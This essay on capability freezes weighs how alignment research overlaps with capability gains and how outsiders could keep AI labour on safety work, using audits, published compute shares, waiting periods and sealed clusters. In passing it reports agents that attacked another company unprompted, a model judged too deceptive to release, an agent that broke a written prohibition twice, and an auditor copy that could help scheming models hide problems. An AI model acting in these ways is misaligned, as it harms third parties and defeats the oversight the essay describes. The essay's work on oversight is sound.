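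InstructGPT did worse than GPT-3 on some public tests of reading comprehension and translation, although the team reduced these losses by mixing in some ordinary pretraining. A freeze based on such tests would have permitted InstructGPT, even though it was much more useful to customers than GPT-3. Frontier models now routinely get the kind of training that InstructGPT received, so another round would probably add much less.

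### Other ways that alignment work helps capability

Better methods of judging answers can improve any model that learns from those judgments. Suppose people compare pairs of research plans and are right 60% of the time. If their errors are independent, a majority vote needs about 65 people to pick the better plan 95% of the time. If a second model points out flaws and this raises each person's accuracy to 80%, seven people are enough. The developer can then train a model to write better plans with about a ninth of the human effort. Alignment researchers want such methods to supervise work that people find hard to check, but a team building a more capable model would want them too.

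Safety testers also try to draw out every skill a model has, because a test that misses a dangerous skill makes the model look safer than it is. The prompts and settings they discover work just as well for users, who can then get more out of the model even though its weights are no more capable. A developer can limit this problem by doing most of this work before the freeze, so that the model's starting score already includes the skills testers uncover.

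Interpretability research might lead to better model designs. If researchers learn how a model looks up facts from earlier in a document, engineers may be able to build a component that does the same job with less compute. This would mostly benefit the next model, since a frozen one keeps its design.

Training a model to be a better alignment researcher is probably the most awkward case, because the model would learn skills that capability research also needs. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* doesn't show how much of the skill would carry over to capability research, because the agents in its main experiments trained other models while their own weights stayed fixed. To find out, a developer could fine-tune a model only on alignment projects and then test it on capability research.

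### Belrose's argument against a pause

In 2023, Nora Belrose, then head of interpretability at the research group EleutherAI, used this overlap to argue that a pause would damage alignment research. Her argument goes roughly like this:

1. Nobody gets a complex system right the first time, so alignment depends on a feedback loop in which researchers watch how a model behaves, correct it and look again.
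2. The techniques that brought real progress, such as training on human feedback, arguably raised capability as well.
3. Alignment and capability are therefore so hard to separate that one may not flourish while the other is on hold.
4. A pause would restrict researchers to models no stronger than GPT-4, which she thought developers could already align fairly well.

She also pointed out that before GPT-3 came out in 2020, alignment researchers had nothing like a general AI system to study, so they mostly worked on theory. She thought this work had achieved very little and had spread some misleading ideas. When critics objected that a pause wouldn't send everyone back to pure theory, she agreed, but still expected the research to get considerably worse.

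Belrose combines the claim that alignment techniques raise capability with the claim that alignment researchers need ever more capable models. The evidence for the two is quite different. Even in 2023, critics replied to the second claim that GPT-4 alone could keep researchers busy for years, since interpretability researchers were still struggling with models the size of GPT-2. They also thought that early theorists had done badly because nobody knew what kind of AI to expect, and that this was no longer true.

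The need for stronger models is less pressing now than it was then, because developers have agents that attacked another company without being instructed to and a model that OpenAI considered too deceptive to release. During a freeze, researchers could repeat the feedback loop many times on failures like these. They couldn't study failures that appear only in stronger models, so Belrose's point would become stronger the longer a freeze lasted.

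The overlap between alignment and capability work varies by technique, and a freeze can treat research on a technique differently from its use. A team could develop a new oversight method on small models and keep it out of the strongest one. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, agents worked for a week on two models with 32 and 72 billion weights, both well below the frontier, and reduced all ten alignment failures together. However, some techniques work only on large models. In *Training Language Models with Language Feedback*, only large models could use written feedback to correct a sentence, so testing the method only on small ones would have made it look useless.

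Techniques held back during a freeze would also remain available after it ended, so developers could then raise capability by applying everything they had learned at once. Soares objects to alignment work that also advances capability because it brings dangerous AI closer. That objection would lose force only while the freeze lasted, because nobody could build the stronger model during that time.

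### Do safety scores follow capability?

One way to look for overlap is to compare many models and see whether the more capable ones also score higher on safety tests. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, did this for 26 chat models:

1. They collected the models' scores on 12 capability benchmarks and put them on a common scale.
2. They found the weighted sum of those scores on which the models differed most. This single number, which captured about 71% of the variation, was each model's capability score.
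3. They ranked the models by capability and by each safety score, then calculated the correlation between the two rankings.

With *m* models and no ties, the correlation is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{m(m^2-1)}$$

where *dᵢ* is the difference between model *i*'s two ranks. A value of 1 means the rankings are identical, and −1 means they are reversed. For comparison, the average correlation between capability benchmarks was 0.68. The table gives some of the results, with every test scored so that higher means safer.

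| What the benchmark tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|
| Understanding long passages, used in oversight research | 0.89 |
| Knowing everyday moral norms | 0.82 |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| Graduate-level science, used in oversight research | 0.78 |
| Giving answers that people prefer (two benchmarks) | 0.79 and 0.62 |
| Having confidence that matches accuracy | 0.20 (with accuracy alone) |
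| Resisting jailbreaks (three kinds) | −0.28 to −0.43 |
| Avoiding sycophancy | −0.67 |
| Lacking knowledge useful for weapons or hacking | −0.81 to −0.88 |

Ren and colleagues found that about half the safety benchmarks they studied tracked capability closely. They warn that developers could therefore present a more capable model as progress on safety, a practice they call safetywashing.

The last row is negative almost by definition, because a model loses safety points for each dangerous question it answers correctly. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) makes a similar point about GPT-5, which people might judge less safe than GPT-2 because it can help design weapons and GPT-2 can't.

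These correlations are weak evidence of what a technique does to a single model. Larger models avoid more misconceptions, but training a model to avoid misconceptions may not make it better at anything else. A high correlation still points to a bad incentive, because a team that needs a better safety score can get one by raising capability.

Ren and colleagues suggest that safety researchers leave alone the problems that more capable models will solve anyway. This advice makes less sense during a freeze, because models stop getting more capable and the frozen copies keep those problems.

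Later studies find a looser connection. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of research on AI agents, concludes that capability and safety improve only partly together. It also finds that safety fine-tuning reduced agents' vulnerability much more than greater capability alone would predict.

In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) tested up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025, measuring capability with MMLU, a general-knowledge test, and GPQA, a science test. Capability correlated at 0.60 with success on retail customer-service tasks, but at −0.44 with avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios. When they expanded the second comparison from 21 models to 40, the correlation weakened to −0.16, although the change was within the margin of error.

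The correlation also depended on the metric. On a test of spotting unsafe behavior in agents' records, the correlation with MMLU was 0.71 for accuracy averaged over safe and unsafe records, but only 0.16 for accuracy on the safe ones. The correlation between two safety tests was −0.64 among seven models and disappeared among 18. With only 26 models, the 2024 correlations could also be somewhat unstable, especially the weaker ones.

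In the expanded group, models with similar capability scores differed in safety depending on which company made them. This fits the idea that developers can change safety without changing capability much, but doesn't prove it.

### Testing one model before and after

A more direct method is to test the same model before and after applying a technique. The evaluator in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* did this to catch damage to general ability. A technique failed if the trained model's 95% confidence interval on any capability test lay entirely below the original model's.

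That check lets any gain through. Enforcing a freeze would require checking for gains, using a more sensitive test. If a model gets 60% of 500 questions right, the 95% confidence interval extends about 4 points either way, so its score would have to rise by more than 8 points before the old and new intervals stopped overlapping. Comparing its old and new answers question by question would reveal smaller changes.

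Small gains also add up. Suppose ten alignment techniques each add half a point on Epoch's index. No single gain would show up, because the index can be off by about two points. Together they would add five points, which is about four months of frontier progress at the recent rate. Testers should therefore compare the current system with the one from the start of the freeze, not with last month's version.

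They would also need to test the original model twice, once with ordinary prompts and once with the best prompts that experts can write. If a technique beats only the ordinary prompts, it has probably made existing skills easier to use. If it beats the expert prompts too, the model may have gained new skills. Regulators might care about both kinds of gain, since most users aren't experts.

Researchers can check safety tests in a similar way. *Psychometric Personality Shaping Modulates Capabilities and Safety in Language Models* (2025) proposes changing a model's apparent personality and seeing whether its scores change. If a safety score changes while the MMLU score stays the same, the safety test is probably measuring more than ability.

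### Which techniques raise capability most?

The evidence supports only a rough order, and most of the placements below are judgments.

| Technique | Likely capability gain | Reason | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training models to do alignment research | High | Capability research needs the same skills | Judgment; the transfer still needs measuring |
| Better methods of judging answers | High | They improve the training signal, and benchmarks used in this field track capability at 0.78 to 0.89 | Judgment with indirect evidence |
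| Drawing out hidden ability | High for users, none in the weights | Worked examples narrowed GPT-3's gap with InstructGPT | Measured in that case; the size elsewhere is a judgment |
| Training on human preferences | High the first time, modest now | Raters preferred a far smaller model in 2022 | First part measured; second part a judgment |
| Honesty training | Low to moderate | Avoiding misconceptions tracks capability, but matching confidence to accuracy barely does | Judgment |
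| Interpretability | Low for a frozen model, uncertain for the next | It may suggest new designs; Ren and colleagues left it out for lack of established benchmarks | Judgment |
| Monitoring and AI control | Low | They can leave the weights alone, though a better monitor may also be a better judge of answers | Judgment |
| Fixing sycophancy or jailbreaks | Low | More capable models did worse on these tests in 2024 | Judgment with indirect evidence |
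| Removing dangerous knowledge | Negative | The aim is to make the model worse at certain tasks | Follows from the goal; side effects need testing |

This order is inconvenient for a freeze. The techniques near the bottom mostly fix faults people can already describe, and AI agents have made progress on several of them. To align models more capable than people, researchers will probably need better ways to judge answers and better automated researchers, which are both at the top.

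A developer could avoid most of the capability creep by working only on the lower half of the table, but its copies would then spend the freeze on the easier part of the problem. It would do better to study oversight methods on small models and test their effect on capability before using them in its strongest model. Training the copies to be better researchers is harder to postpone, because the benefit comes from using them during the freeze. The developer would have to accept weaker alignment researchers or let the training use up some of the margin below the capability limit.

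## Can rules keep the labor on safety and off the next model?

Even a well-enforced limit on capability does not restrict what the copies work on. A developer could keep its models frozen while every copy spent six months designing the next model, so that training could begin the day the freeze ended. For a freeze to produce alignment research, it also needs a rule about what the copies work on, and someone outside the company must be able to tell whether the developer is following it.

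### A grader with two uses

Suppose a safety team wants a better way to grade long research tasks, such as an experiment that takes an agent four days. The team asks its copies to build a grader, a model that reads the whole record of the work and gives it the score an expert reviewer would. This would be very useful in a freeze, since people can't read everything that thousands of copies write. But the developer could also use the scores as the reward in reinforcement learning to train its next model to be a better researcher.

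Building a grader takes the same AI copies, code and skills whether it is meant for safety work or for training the next model. The only difference is whether its scores go to a reviewer or to a training algorithm, and that may depend on a few lines of code that someone writes months later. The developer knows what its training team is planning, but an inspector sees a project called "grader" and has to take the company's word for how it will be used.

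Inspectors also can't tell from a distance whether AI labor is going to safety or to the next model. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* points out that a data center training a new model looks the same from outside as one answering users' questions. The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty had a similar problem, and left out underground nuclear tests because nobody could detect them from far away. A rule about AI labor therefore needs either people inside the company or something easier to observe than the purpose of the research.

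### Publishing instead of classifying

AI Futures Project thinks a regulator would find it very hard to separate safety research from capability research, because companies know more than regulators and most projects are probably a mixture. Its August 2026 proposal tries to make the distinction unnecessary. A developer would have to divide its compute like this:

- at least 70% to run models for outside customers
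- at least 25% for safety research whose code and results it publishes
- the remaining 5% for whatever it likes, including capability work

Auditors with extensive access inside the company would check the split. For the 25%, they would mostly need to check that the company had published the work, whatever it was about.

This relies on competition between companies. A company that did capability research in the published share would pay for the work and give its rivals the results, so it would do better to keep that research in the unpublished 5%. Anyone reading the published code could also notice flagrant abuse.

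If a company spent half its compute on research and gave safety 12% of that, which was safety's share of Anthropic's AI-run research in July, safety would get 6% of the company's total compute. Requiring at least 25% of the total to go to safety would roughly quadruple that.

Under this scheme, the safety team could build its grader but would have to publish it. The company could then train its next model with the grader, and so could everyone else, so publication would remove the company's competitive advantage without preventing the capability gain. During a freeze, this could make matters worse, because every developer would get a useful training method at once, including any that the freeze didn't bind.

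The group expects some of this. In its projections, it assumes that the safety research advances capability as much as another 5% of compute would. If *c* is the share of compute for capability work, *s* the share for safety, and ℓ the capability progress from a unit of safety compute relative to a unit of capability compute, then

$$\text{effective capability share} = c + \ell s$$

With *c* = 5%, *s* = 25% and ℓ = 0.2, the effective share is 10%. The 0.2 is an assumption, and at ℓ = 0.5 the effective share would be 17.5%, more than three times the official 5%. A full capability freeze would set *c* to zero, but safety work would still produce some capability progress.

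This is why AI Futures Project would start with a safety minimum of only about 5%. Even if companies effectively used all of it for capability, that would add only five percentage points. The government would adjust the rules until the research produced safety progress without too much capability progress, then raise the minimum toward 25%. That could take much of a six-month freeze, so adjusting the rules beforehand would help a lot. The group recommends that companies and the government try a minimum of 5% to 20% now.

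The main drawback is that researchers might not be able to use the company's best methods. If they had to publish all their code, the company would keep its secret production code out of their experiments. The safety team might then build its grader with public tools and test it on an older model's work, and the grader might do badly on the agents whose research most needed checking.

As a compromise, the group would let companies withhold some code by prior agreement, such as code that would reveal a model's architecture. Researchers could ask auditors for further exceptions. The auditors would see the full records and make sure the company still published any capability progress. To do that, they would have to decide what counts as capability progress, and requiring publication was supposed to avoid that judgment. However, they would only have to make it in disputed cases.

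The rule would also need a deadline for publication, because a company that could publish its grader a year after building it would have a year's head start. Some safety results, such as a reliable way around a model's safeguards, are dangerous to publish at all.

AI Futures Project thinks another version is competitive with this one. Auditors would decide directly whether the reserved compute was going to safety research, and estimate how much the company would gain by applying any capability insights to its frontier models. The government would then adjust the safety minimum based on those gains. For the grader, the auditors would have to estimate how much learning from its scores would improve the next model. The obvious way to find out is to train a model on those scores, but that is capability research.

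### Fourteen days at Anthropic

Anthropic's rule of November 30 restricts which model can do capabilities research. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, the company will not use that model for "research aimed at improving the capabilities of future AI models" (quoted from the essay in Häggström, 2026, *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*). The rule exempts alignment, security and other safety work.

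Amodei wants Congress to require a longer wait of 60 to 90 days. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that a qualified agency could extend it. Amodei compares the wait to a control rod in a nuclear reactor, because it would keep the loop of AI improving AI under control and give people time to study a model before it helps build the next one. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving* reports that Anthropic may lengthen its own waiting period over time.

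A waiting period slows a feedback loop but doesn't freeze capability, because human researchers and older models continue capability research during the wait, and the new model joins them when the wait ends. The table assumes that a developer finishes a frontier model every 90 days and that Epoch's index rises by 14 points a year.

| Wait | Share of the time that the newest model is barred | Average gap between the newest model and the best permitted one | Longest possible delay over six generations |
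|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 16% | 0.5 points | 84 days |
| 60 days | 67% | 2.3 points | 360 days |
| 90 days | 100% | 3.5 points | 540 days |

A 14-day wait creates a gap too small for Epoch's index to measure reliably. With a 90-day wait, the developer would always do capability research with the previous generation, a real restriction but a much weaker one than AI Futures Project's nine-month rule. The actual delays would be shorter than those in the last column because work continues during each wait.

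The figure of six generations comes from Häggström, who assumes this many would follow once recursive self-improvement takes off and considers the assumption optimistic. He finds the 14-day wait so inadequate that it nearly leaves him speechless, and he is probably right that it is too short to slow development much. Anthropic calls the wait an experiment and a first small step. It may be more useful as practice for the company in separating the two kinds of work.

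The rule favors safety labor because, for two weeks, copies of the best model can do alignment research but not capability research. However, the company doesn't have to run more copies on alignment during that time. It could use the chips to serve customers, or to run an older model that is still improving the next one.

The rule's effect also depends on what counts as research "aimed at" improving capability. A team that wants the grader for checking alignment work could have the new model start building it on the first day. If the finished grader ran on the new model, using its scores to train a successor would presumably break the rule until the fifteenth day. If the grader ran on an older model, the training team could argue that they were free to use it immediately, even though the new model had built it.

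Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that Anthropic draws this line for itself. The essay suggests that an evaluator could judge which side a project falls on, but it doesn't say anyone will check the 14 days, record which jobs used the new model or publish the record. Amodei had argued for legislation on the grounds that letting big technology companies regulate themselves is not enough, and the blog uses that argument against the rule.

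Under a law, the government would have to choose who classifies the research. Freedom Bunker reports that Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video startup, objects that the regulator is a single point of failure in Amodei's plan. The objection applies especially to the exemption for safety work, because an official who decides what qualifies could be strict with one company and lenient with another. AI Futures Project considers compute shares better in this respect than rules that rest on an assessor's judgment, because the shares would apply equally to every frontier company and violations would be easier to catch.

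The group also suggests a way to combine an exemption with publication. It proposes this for its nine-month rule, but the idea would also suit a waiting period. Newer models could do safety research only on the compute reserved for published work, and the company would do no other AI safety research. The safety team could then use the new model for its grader from the first day, as long as it published the result, and auditors wouldn't have to ask what the team intended.

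### Inspectors inside the company

Anyone who has to judge a company's intentions should be able to see what the company is doing. Amodei's September plan included embedded evaluators, a permanent outside team with roughly the same access as employees. In The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he says they could check "at the level of nuts and bolts" whether a company follows the practices it claims to. Anthropic has since begun working with such evaluators, and Altman said OpenAI would adopt the idea too, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*.

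An evaluator like this could make a much better decision than one based on the project's title. They could ask who requested the grader, read the team's plans and find out whether the reinforcement learning team was waiting for it. They could let the safety team build it on condition that nobody connected it to a training run, and check back a month later.

It wouldn't take an enormous staff. If 10,000 researcher-equivalents each finish a project every 120 working days, they finish about 83 projects a day. At two hours per project, classifying all of them would take about 21 people, and classifying a random tenth would take two. If the company had diverted 20 projects to capability work, the chance that at least one was in the sample would be

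$$1 - 0.9^{20} \approx 0.88$$

If evaluators check a random 10% of projects, they will probably catch a lab that habitually diverts labor, but they have only a 10% chance of checking a single diverted project, however important it is. They should therefore always check the projects that use the most compute.

AI could read all the records instead of a sample. The AI Futures Project thinks auditors could learn, with some trial and error, to tell from a model's activity whether it is helping with AI research, and that AI could help them do this. A company could let a copy of the AI read its secrets and give a verdict, then wipe the copy's memory, which it can't do with a human auditor.

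False alarms would add work for human reviewers. Suppose an AI auditor reads the daily logs of 30,000 agents, 1% of which are doing forbidden work. If it catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 2% of the rest, it will produce 864 flags a day, of which 270 are correct. At 15 minutes each, people would need 216 hours a day to review them, which is the work of 27 full-time staff. These figures hold only if the logs show whether the work is forbidden. The logs of the agents that built the grader wouldn't show this, because they would look the same whatever the developer meant to do with it.

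It would be better for the auditor to track how the grader is used after it is finished. Every training run that used its scores would have to call the grader, and the logs would show those calls. The auditor could then permit building the grader but report any forbidden use of it. An engineer could still read the safety team's code and write her own version, though, and the logs wouldn't record that the idea had spread.

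An auditor that is a copy of the same model might miss what the working copies missed, or help them hide problems if the model were scheming. A model from another company would be safer in that respect, but the developer would have to let a rival's model read its research, even if only inside a sealed system.

### Separate clusters

Access controls don't depend on anyone reading logs. The Tech Trenches writer, who runs coding agents every day, once wrote a prohibition in capital letters, and an agent broke it twice. The writer concluded that an agent can ignore a written rule but can't ignore a block in the code.

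Companies already have the beginnings of such a system. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January, moves 100 staff to safety* that Anthropic has built highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models and plans to move more of its research into similar environments. It did this to prevent theft, but a developer could use the same methods to keep safety labor away from the next model. Copies in a safety cluster would have the frozen model, the research library and enough chips for experiments. They would have no access to the code for the next pretraining run, and their work could leave only through a checkpoint.

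The safety team could then build the grader and use it on other work inside the cluster without asking anyone. A reviewer would have to classify the grader only if the team wanted to take it out, and that reviewer could refuse to release it to the training team. Most notes and intermediate results would never leave the cluster, so this is far less work than classifying every task.

A wall has some of the same drawbacks as full publication. Researchers who want to know why the company's real training process produces deceptive models need to see that process, and a strict wall would hide it from them. According to Mathur, the dozens of employees Anthropic first moved to safety came mainly from reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference. Their experience is valuable to the safety teams, but if they return to their old jobs after a freeze, they will know how to use what those teams built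 and will carry that knowledge back across the wall.

The most complete separation would be to have another organization do the work. AI Futures Project proposes letting companies meet the safety minimum by donating compute to outside nonprofits, which have no next model to improve and so have little reason to divert the labor. A nonprofit could build the grader solely to check research. But to test the grader properly, the nonprofit would still need records from the developer's agents, and perhaps the developer's model weights.

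### Holding results back

A developer could also allow the research but keep the results out of use. Outlook India reports that in September Musk doubted research itself would slow but thought companies could withhold new capabilities from public deployment. Withholding a model from the public would do little for a freeze, because its developer could still use it to help build the next one. A useful version would have to restrict the company's own teams, for instance by having an outside body keep sensitive methods until the freeze ended.

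Under a strict version of this rule, the team could finish the grader but couldn't use it to check the copies' research, which was the reason for building it. A looser version could let the team use the grader for checking but not for training. Inspectors would then need to monitor how the team used it, as they would without the rule.

Publishing a method that raises capability gives the gain to everyone. A developer could instead publish only its safety findings and withhold such methods, so that nobody gets the gain for now. Someone would have to sort one from the other, and the withheld methods would accumulate. AI Futures Project worries that idle compute could become "dry tinder" under an international agreement, making AI progress very fast if the agreement collapsed. A store of unused training methods would add to that risk. Releasing the methods one at a time, and testing the resulting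 model after each, would at least spread out the jump in capability.

The grader is easier to regulate under a real freeze than under a slowdown. While developers keep training frontier models, they could use its scores in a training run at any time. A freeze that caps training rules out frontier runs, so inspectors can concentrate on the smaller runs the cap allows. They could let the safety team build the grader, let reviewers use it, and bar it from any run that trains the frozen model. An inspector can enforce that rule by checking what the grader is connected to, without judging why anyone built it. The rule doesn't stop copies of the frozen model from writing plans for the next model during the freeze, because a plan needs no training run. To limit that, a developer would have to keep the copies away from pretraining code and let outsiders inspect their work.
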